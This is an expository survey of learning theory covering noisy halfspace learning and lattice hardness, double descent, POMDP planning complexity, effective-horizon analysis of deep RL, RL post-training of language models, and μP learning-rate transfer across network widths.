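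It also helps to assume that the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. With adversarial noise, a known method then gets within ε of the lowest possible error in time of about M^(1/ε²), up to constants in the exponent. For ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, making the method far too slow in practice, and Tiegel shows that a large improvement is unlikely. With bounded noise on the same inputs, and a boundary that splits the data evenly, a method by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues has an exponent that does not depend on ε.

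According to *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), bounded noise is no harder to learn from than random noise when a gap separates the two classes. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives an efficient method for this case that needs close to the fewest possible examples.

*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) makes progress on adversarial noise itself. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and the learner can request the label of any string. Neeman's algorithm gets within ε of the best halfspace's accuracy in time poly(n) + 2^(poly(1/ε)), where "poly" means some polynomial. The best earlier method took n^(poly(1/ε)). High accuracy still requires a lot of computation, but the exponential term no longer depends on n.

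### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

Hardness results of this kind depend on unproven assumptions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted one popular assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a basic logic puzzle with n variables takes time exponential in n. Daniely instead assumes that no polynomial-time method can recognise certain random logic puzzles as unsolvable. The new algorithm does not refute this, because a running time of 2^(o(n)) can still be far longer than any polynomial.

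A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Tiegel assumes that even a quantum computer cannot quickly estimate, to within a polynomial factor, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in an arbitrary lattice.

In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. It exploits extra algebraic structure that designers build into lattices to make encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks had ignored this structure, treating structured lattices as no easier to break than generic ones.

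Tiegel's theorem relies on generic lattices, so it appears to be unaffected, although the paper's title also mentions "integral lattices", which might suggest a broader result. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, reports that Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for these systems. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson likewise describes the generic problems as "apparently still standing" in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026).

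Two other attempts came closer. In August, the cryptographer Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for generic lattice problems, which would have broken the assumption. Nine days later, three researchers proved that the algorithm could not work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts.

Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack that runs on ordinary computers and to extend it to some generic problems. In the structured case, the attack takes roughly 2^(n/√log n) time for the most favourable settings. For large n, this is slower than the 2^(n^δ) attacks, with δ below 1, that Tiegel's assumption rules out.

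### Fitting noise in linear regression

Parity and halfspaces are examples of problems where learning from noisy labels becomes intractable. In linear regression the computation is easy, and the question is instead how much the noise reduces the accuracy of the answer.

The learner has n examples and p parameters. Each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ², and the true weight vector has squared length r². When p exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, including the noise. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, or length. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyses this minimum-norm solution.

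In the simplest case the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance (here 1). Let γ = p/n, and let the risk be the average squared difference between the prediction and the noiseless answer. For large n and p,

risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

The terms with σ² are the damage from fitting noise. The term with r² is the part of the true signal that the solution misses because it has too few examples. With 1,000 parameters, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

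| Examples | γ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 909 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The risk rises sharply where the numbers of parameters and examples are about equal, then falls again. This is the peak of double descent. The first descent is missing because even the smallest model in this formula includes every relevant input. Near the peak, always predicting zero would give a lower risk, 5, than learning from the data. Collecting more data can also increase the risk, which triples when the number of examples goes from 500 to 909.

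The peak occurs because a model with barely enough parameters often has to use huge weights to fit the noise, while spare parameters let it use small ones. Suppose the true weights are zero, the only training example has the input 0.1, and noise has made its label 0.5. A model with one weight has to set it to 5 to fit the label, and it will then make big mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the model also has a second input, which equals 1 in this training example, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.05 and 0.5.

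But double descent is a weak argument for large models in this setting. Beyond the peak, the lowest risk is about 3.5, near γ = 1.8, and any γ below about 0.78 gives a lower risk. Penalizing large weights can also avoid the peak. At γ = 1.1, the best penalty cuts the risk from 10.5 to about 2.0, as Jeffares and van der Schaar would expect.

### When fitting noise does no harm

Inputs that vary equally in every direction are a bad case for fitting noise. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) what the inputs must look like for the damage to vanish. They order the directions of the data by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and separate the k strongest from the rest. Leaving out constants, the damage from noise is

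σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

R is the effective number of weak directions. If they all have the same variance, R is the number of them. The damage is small when, compared with the number of examples, there are far fewer strong directions and far more weak ones. The learner can recover the signal only if the total variance is also small enough compared with n times the largest variance.

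With 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001, k/n is 0.01 and n/R is 0.001. Fitting the noise then adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the test error, even though the model reproduces every wrong label exactly. In the isotropic case at γ = 1.1, it adds ten times the noise variance.

The model stores the errors in the weak directions. Each training example has its own random pattern across the million weak directions, and these patterns barely overlap, so the model can correct its output on one training example with little effect on the others or on new examples. The linear classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter used against uniform convergence memorised its training examples in much the same way.

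*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) finds limits to benign overfitting even within linear regression. If the best prediction is not exactly a weighted sum of the inputs, the minimum-norm solution will generally not approach the best linear one, however much data it gets. The paper also finds that benign overfitting generally fails in some natural extensions of linear regression. Hardly any real dataset is exactly linear, so the case where overfitting is harmless is narrow.

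Real networks don't seem to meet the condition fully either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels, the noise raised test error. Language models that see most of their text only once are unlikely to fit its noise exactly, so the theory may hardly apply to them.

### What this does to the argument from noise

The amount of noise is a poor guide to how hard a learning problem is. A learner can find a three-bit parity with a quarter of its labels wrong, while a far smaller share of wrong labels, in the worst places, can make a halfspace impossible to learn in a reasonable time. Difficulty also depends on whether the errors are random or systematic and on the structure of the inputs. The fact that real data are noisy therefore doesn't establish, by itself, how hard they are to learn from.

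Real labelling errors are probably a mixture of random and systematic ones. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button produces something like random noise. An annotator who takes every husky for a wolf produces systematic errors, which violate the assumption that no label is wrong more than half the time. But systematic errors alone don't make a problem as hard as Tiegel's, which also requires a cryptographically hidden direction, and there is no reason to think that photographs contain one.

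The argument's premises that exact solutions are intractable and that networks work well anyway are also in tension. If gradient descent reaches a useful accuracy on a task, the task cannot be as hard for it as a large parity. The success of networks is therefore evidence that practical tasks are easier than the worst cases, which leaves room for a theory of practical tasks. Such a theory would need to explain what makes them easier, and the results on halfspaces and regression do this only for inputs much simpler than photographs or text.

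### The three tests

The risk formula passes the prediction test within its own setting. Given γ, r² and σ², it predicts the size of the error and the location of the peak before anyone runs the regression. The hardness theorems predict failure only for the worst data in a class, and they give no error rate for a particular dataset.

The theory of noisy equations has influenced decisions in cryptography more than in machine learning. Web browsers and messaging services such as Signal now use ML-KEM, an encryption standard whose security depends on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations over structured lattices. Since the November results, CIRG has advised adopters to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The regression results give engineers who train networks a good reason to penalise large weights when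 the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, but most would have done so anyway.

Only some of these results are known to apply to large models. Tiegel's theorem covers every polynomial-time learner, however many parameters it has, so if the lattice assumption is right, no future network trained in polynomial time will learn all halfspaces under adversarial noise. The formulas for double descent and benign overfitting describe linear models, and nobody has shown that the inputs of a large network satisfy Bartlett and colleagues' condition.

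## Acting on noisy observations

A robot that mistakes one corridor for another will drive down the wrong one, and what it sees next will depend on that mistake. Errors can therefore build up, unlike those of a classifier labeling separate photographs. Some of the theoretical results about such decisions are discouraging, including a proof that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind.

### States and beliefs

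The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, and two functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent always knows which state it is in.

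A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward when T and R are known. For an MDP one can work backwards from the end. With t steps left, the value of a state is

Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. According to Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, this takes roughly K⁴ operations if there are at most K states, actions and steps. For K = 100 that is 100 million, which a laptop can do in about a second.

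In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the state is hidden. The agent gets only an observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o) after action a leads to state s′. One of Dobson and colleagues' examples is deciding when to feed a baby, whose hunger a parent has to infer from fussiness and the time since the last feed. The agent's belief b gives the probability of each state in light of everything so far, and Bayes' rule updates it:

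b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum, now over the possible previous states, gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its future. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs.

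### The tiger problem

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes the usual teaching example, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Finding the treasure earns 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100. The player can also give up 1 point to listen, which indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

The player starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. One report of a growl on the left raises the belief that the tiger is there to 0.85. A second report of a growl on the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. A left report and a right report cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other.

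| Lead | Belief | Expected points from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A player who acts on the most likely state will open a door after one report and lose points on average. If the game ends when a door opens, the best policy is to listen until one side has three more reports than the other. This takes 4.2 reports on average and earns about 5.2 points after deducting the points lost by listening. With perfect hearing, the player would earn 9.

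For problems with too many states to list, a particle filter approximates the update. It keeps a sample of guessed states and copies or discards them according to how well they explain each observation. In the tiger example in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), the share of guesses with the tiger on the left rises from about 0.5 to about 0.85 after one observation.

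### How hard planning is

A policy for a POMDP must specify an action after every possible series of observations. With two possible observations, a four-step policy needs one first action, two second actions, four third actions and eight fourth actions, for a total of 15 choices. If there are three actions, as in the tiger problem, there are 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million. With five steps there are about 600 trillion, and with ten steps about 10⁴⁸⁸.

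A planner doesn't have to check every policy. After 20 reports in the tiger problem, there are about a million possible histories but only 21 possible beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues also found that most policies are usually no better than the alternatives at any belief, so a planner can discard them early.

However, no shortcut is likely to work every time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the states are only partially observed. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time method for a PSPACE-complete problem would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class, which hardly any computer scientist expects. The original theorem concerns finding the optimum almost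 exactly, but later researchers proved that getting within a fixed distance of it is also PSPACE-hard.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that the problem becomes undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy is worth more than a given amount. This holds with or without discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.

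Their result about approximation covers only undiscounted rewards. For example, *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of reaching a goal is above two-thirds or below one-third. Discounting makes approximation possible in principle. If rewards lose 5% of their value with each step and no reward exceeds 100 points, all the rewards after step 200 are worth at most 0.07 points in total. A planner can ignore them and solve the remaining finite problem, although that may still take far too long.

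Despite undecidability, algorithms can also exist for particular kinds of POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues found one for problems in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. Their algorithm approximates the best chance of reaching a goal to any desired accuracy, and they say it covers the tiger problem. But the upper bound they prove on its running time is triply exponential, so the result shows that approximation is possible without providing a practical planner. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies another class, in which the agent has some chance of learning each state it visits.

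### Expected utility without noise

An agent that picks the action with the highest average reward maximises expected utility, which economists usually treat as the standard of rational choice. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that the calculation is intractable in most situations, so the axioms are implausible as a description of people.

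They compare two tasks. In one, each of ten securities will pay either a dollar or nothing, and an investor sees thirty signals about each security. Each signal is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule works easily here, because the majority of a security's signals will be right about 98% of the time.

In the other task, a security pays out if a certain item belongs in the best possible knapsack. The knapsack can hold a weight of 265, and there are ten items to choose from. Their values and weights are all known, but the best combination is hard to spot. Packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first gives a total value of 322, compared with the best possible total of 375. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known polynomial-time method always finds the best answer.

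Learning from random samples is also a poor strategy here. There are 82 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing else fits, so someone could simply list them. Drawing them at random would take about 245 attempts for a 95% chance of hitting the best one. (Bossaerts and colleagues say about 400, but that doesn't follow from the 1-in-82 chance per draw that they assume.)

Defenders of Savage often say that people only behave *as if* they did the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that anyone whose choices always match the answer to an intractable problem must have solved it. This is a convincing objection to the claim that people choose perfectly, but a weaker one to the claim that they come close. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that many problems are as hard to approximate as to solve. For the knapsack problem, however, known methods get within 1% of the best value in polynomial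 time.

They also accept that little is known about how hard everyday decisions are. In one experiment with 10 to 12 items, about 77% of participants solved the easiest knapsack problems and about 7% solved the hardest. This is good evidence that complexity limits people, but it doesn't show that *most* decisions are intractable, and the paper concludes only that "many" are. The comparison counts against the argument that noise defeats theory, because the noisy task was the easy one.

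### When observations are informative

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, looked closely at the problems behind the old hardness results. In the simpler of the 1987 constructions, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if every observation is at least slightly informative, and made this precise with a number γ. For any two beliefs b and b′,

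‖P(b) − P(b′)‖ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖

Here P(b) is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½.

Under this condition, a wrong starting belief soon stops mattering. If an agent starts by treating all S states as equally likely, its belief after t steps will differ from the correct one by at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S on average. The agent therefore needs to remember only its recent history. Golowich and colleagues used this to find a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed γ, without restricting how the hidden state changes. It is sensible to make an assumption about the observations instead, because engineers can install a better sensor more often than they can change how the world behaves.

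The algorithm is still far from practical. With the half-random sensor, 100 states and a tolerated error of 0.01 in the belief, the formula requires the agent to remember 143 steps. If there are three actions, about 10³⁵⁴ histories of that length are possible.

The tiger problem does not quite meet the condition either, because the theorem requires informative observations whatever the agent does. Listening alone has γ = 0.7, but under the specification in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a player who opens a door hears a random report.

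Golowich and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even for a fixed γ.

Dobson and colleagues replaced the condition with a weaker one that is easier to check. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if the state can be guessed correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If each observation could come from at most four states, guessing among them at random gives ρ = ¼.

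With ρ = ½, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one of the last ten guesses is right. The agent doesn't know which one, so it tracks the probability that each was the latest correct guess. This is enough to plan in quasi-polynomial time at any fixed ρ. A linear program can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

### How much data a decision problem needs

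Unlike a planner, a learner has to discover the rules of its world, and it only gets data about the actions it tries. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of how hard this is, the decision-estimation coefficient, intended as a counterpart to the VC dimension used for classifiers.

Suppose the learner has a class of possible models of the world and a current estimate. It chooses its policy at random from a distribution p, and an opponent then picks the true model M from the class. The coefficient is

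min over p, max over M of the average of [ reward lost in M − λ × information gained ]

The reward lost is measured against the best policy for M. The information gained is a squared distance between what M and the current estimate predict the learner will see, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. A small coefficient means that the learner can always arrange for expensive mistakes to be instructive ones. With a finite class, the total loss over N rounds is then roughly at most

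N × coefficient + λ × ln(number of models)

For a choice among ten slot machines that pay between 0 and 1, the coefficient is about 10/λ. With a thousand candidate models and the best choice of λ, the loss averages about 0.17 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.017 over a million.

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do well when the coefficient is large. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the same quantity determines how much the algorithm explores. The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows the gap but does not remove the term for the number of models, which appears only in the upper bound.

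This theory is impressively general, but it has the same weakness as VC dimension. It describes the worst model in a class, and any class broad enough to include all video games will include some models that nobody can learn quickly. It also measures how much data is needed but not how much computing time.

### A test on 155 environments

Deep reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It masters some games and fails completely at others, and a useful theory should predict which. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested whether existing theory can. It took 155 environments from popular benchmarks, including shortened Atari games, and listed every state of each, tens of millions in some cases. All the environments were deterministic, meaning that the same action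 in the same state always had the same result.

They could then calculate several theoretical bounds on the number of training steps needed and compare them with two popular algorithms, PPO and DQN. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. The results for PPO were:

| Bound | Rank correlation with actual training steps | Typical factor of error | Correct about success or failure |
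|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The worst-case bound was almost useless, since always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The strategic-exploration bound was the closest in size but ranked the environments badly. It describes algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, whereas PPO and DQN explore more or less at random.

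The effective horizon came from a surprising observation. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could play perfectly by asking at each step which action would turn out best if it played at random from then on. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a simple algorithm for a game with A actions and T steps:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the game. Do this m times and average the total reward.
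3. Take the first action of the best sequence, and repeat from the next step.

This uses T²Aᵏm steps of play, or T²A^H, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If k = 1 and m = 81 are enough in a 50-step game with three actions, then H = 5 and the algorithm needs about 600,000 steps. The worst case for such a game is about 10²⁵ steps.

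The measure fits familiar experiences. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, so H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a point, H is small. It stays small even if the game awards all the points at the end, because the random play in step 2 still reaches them.

The comparison clearly favors the effective horizon, though less so for DQN, where it predicted success or failure correctly 86% of the time, compared with 85% for two older bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues also say the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of reward shaping (adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning). That is generous, because the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the planning-window bound reached 0.70 for DQN.

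The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the measure to games with random events, where the agent can't just memorise a sequence of actions. Its algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random but fits a function to the results to estimate the value of each action. SQIRL performed about as similarly to PPO and DQN as they did to each other, although it failed in some environments where at least one of them succeeded.

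### Reinforcement learning for language models

Companies now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics. In the simplest version, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the model earns a reward only if a checker accepts the final answer. Such a reward is hard to find by random exploration, but the training works because the base model (the model before this training) already writes sensible text.

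How often training finds a correct solution to reinforce depends heavily on the base model. If a solution needs 30 correct steps in a row, a base model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 will solve the problem about once in 24 attempts. If the probability is 0.5, the first success takes about a billion attempts. A checker that could reward each correct step separately would cut this to about 60 tries.

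Theorists call the probability that a base model assigns to good answers its coverage. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a result by Chen and colleagues that coverage influences how well later procedures can recover good answers, and that the model's average loss alone does not capture this influence. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final answers earn a reward, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model.

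*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea directly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The unmodified model almost never produced a chosen target text, and reinforcement learning on it failed completely. After some training on examples, the model produced the text 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning then succeeded.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can teach a model anything new. Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts, but the base models often caught up when allowed many. This suggests that training mainly made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

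*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation, in which very strong training keeps only some of the base model's strategies and scales up their probabilities. For example, a base model might use one strategy 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training rewards only the first, the trained model will always solve problems that suit that strategy but never solve problems that need the second. The base model would have a 99% chance of solving a problem of the second kind within 256 attempts.

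The measured differences can be much smaller. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a trained version of the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 66.8% of problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 68.3%. A method that used both models at every token reached 72.5%, so training did seem to have suppressed something useful in the base model. These results don't set a permanent limit, because developers can add worked examples or easier problems and then train again from the improved model.

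### The three tests

The effective horizon often estimates PPO's training time to within a factor of 31. But calculating it requires a complete map of the environment, and anyone who has that map can find the best policy without training a network. Coverage is a cruder guide, but it is available before training. If a base model fails all 300 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 1%, and training on that problem alone will start slowly.

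Developers can also use coverage to decide when to provide worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. The POMDP model gives robot designers a principled way to decide when gathering information is worthwhile, although most of the planners they use lack guarantees. The hardness theorems are useful mainly as a warning against looking for a planner that always works.

Undecidability applies to every algorithm, so making AI systems larger won't overcome it. The effective horizon is much harder to apply to large models, because a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, too many for the states to be listed. The arguments about coverage don't depend on a model's size, but the Qwen experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models.

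## Infinitely wide networks and the transfer of learning rates

The effective horizon is harder to apply to larger models, but another line of theory gets more accurate as networks grow. In a very wide network, the differences between neurons average out, much like those between molecules in a gas. This theory began as abstract mathematics and led to a rule for choosing learning rates that several companies have used to train language models.

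### Two infinite-width limits

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and an output scaling factor s computes f(x) = s × [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)].

Before training, the weights are random numbers of ordinary size, so the neurons' contributions partly cancel and their sum is typically about √n. Setting s = n^(−1/2) therefore gives an initial output of about 1 at any width. Gradient descent, however, pushes all the contributions in whichever direction reduces the loss, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to change by about 1/(sn):

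| Width n | Change per neuron, s = n^(−1/2) | Change per neuron, s = n^(−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

With s = n^(−1/2), the neurons in a very wide network hardly change, even though the output changes a lot. Over such small movements the network behaves almost exactly like its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

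Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. It lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This linearised network is a linear function of its weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Its training depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much learning about one input affects the output for another. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent on the example x′ changes the output for x by the learning rate times K(x, x′) times the error on x′. With a learning rate of 0.1, a kernel value of 2 and an output for x′ that is 0.5 too low, the output for x rises by 0.1.

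In the infinite-width limit the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so theorists can solve for the final network with kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Simon and colleagues report that this accurately predicts test error for linearised networks and reproduces double descent. But in this regime, which theorists call "lazy", the hidden neurons respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network doesn't learn features. As a result, the approximation often overestimates how many examples real networks need. It may be better for fine-tuning, since some evidence suggests that language models stay close to the linearised regime during that stage.

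With s = n^(−1), each contribution changes by about 1 at any width, and the neurons can specialise. This is called the feature-learning, or rich, regime. The kernel now changes during training, so the kernel-regression solution no longer applies. Theorists instead track the distribution of weights across all the neurons, which evolves predictably. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory. Several groups worked it out in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer.

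Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference in 2019 with an experiment that Simon and colleagues have reproduced. A "teacher" network with three neurons supplied the correct outputs for two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" with 200 neurons learned to match them. The student's output was the sum of its neurons' contributions multiplied by α/200. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew a great deal and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, and the lazy student still reduced the loss by fitting the outputs with its initial random directions.

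Both students had the same width, so width alone doesn't make a network lazy. At this width, the n^(−1/2) scaling corresponds to an α of about 14, and the n^(−1) scaling to an α of 1. Anyone building a large network therefore has to decide how its scale should change with width, and that choice also affects the learning rate.

### Why the best learning rate drifts

A very small calculation shows the problem. It adapts an example by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*. The network has one input, fixed at 1, and no curve σ, so its output is

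f = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ

where the u's are the input weights and the v's are the output weights. Under standard settings, each u starts with variance 1, each v starts with variance 1/n, and both have the same learning rate η. Suppose the output is 1 too low. Gradient descent adds ηuᵢ to each vᵢ and ηvᵢ to each uᵢ, which raises the output by

η(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + η(v₁² + … + vₙ²) + a negligible term in η²

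The first bracket is approximately n and the second is approximately 1. A single step corrects the error if η(n + 1) = 1, so the best learning rate is about 0.0099 at width 100 and 0.0001 at width 10,000. Using the narrow network's best rate on the wide one would change the output by 99 instead of 1.

Dividing the learning rate by the width prevents the explosion, but the first layer of a wide network then hardly learns. At width 10,000, changes to the input weights supply only about one ten-thousandth of the correction.

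The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, fixes both problems by treating the layers differently. Each v starts with the smaller variance 1/n², the output weights get the learning rate η/n, and the input weights get ηn. The two parts of the correction become

(η/n) × n = η and ηn × (n × 1/n²) = η

The best η is therefore ½ at any width, and each layer contributes half of the change in the output. An engineer can find η on a small network and use the same value for a large one.

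Most language models use Adam, a version of gradient descent that makes every weight's step roughly the same size however large its gradient is. This changes how the learning rate should scale with the network's width. A hidden neuron adds up n inputs, so if small changes to its n weights all push the sum the same way, their total effect grows in proportion to n, and the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and involves no such sum, so its learning rate should not change as the network gets wider.

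### From the 2022 experiments to current models

Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP in 2021 while classifying the possible infinite-width limits of deep networks. The 2022 paper tested whether it was useful. In image classifiers with standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192, less than the 32-fold drop suggested by the one-step calculation but enough to ruin a network that used the wrong value. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

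Yang and colleagues then tuned small language models and copied the settings to large ones:

| Large model | Small model tuned | Cost of tuning | Loss, copied settings | Loss, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million parameters | About one full training run | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million parameters | 7% of a full training run | 1.98 | 2.03 |

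When they copied BERT's settings in the same way without μP, training diverged. The GPT-3 result is not entirely clean, because the comparison model mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions and the μP model needed higher numerical precision to avoid crashing. The μP model did better than the original on most of the reported tests, but not all.

μP saves compute by avoiding hyperparameter searches at full size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes a run in which a model with 3.7 billion parameters took 100 hours on 128 chips. The paper estimates that trying every combination of eight values for each of two hyperparameters at that size would take nearly 820,000 chip-hours, which the researchers avoided by using μP.

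Making a network deeper requires its own scaling rule. In most deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running total. Over L layers, this total grows roughly as √L if the outputs are unrelated and as L if they are aligned, so theorists multiply each layer's output by either L^(−1/2) or L^(−1). In the L^(−1) limit, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while in the L^(−1/2) limit it resembles a random walk. Simon and colleagues note that the two rules lead transformers, the networks behind current language models, to different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit matters more. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth at all.

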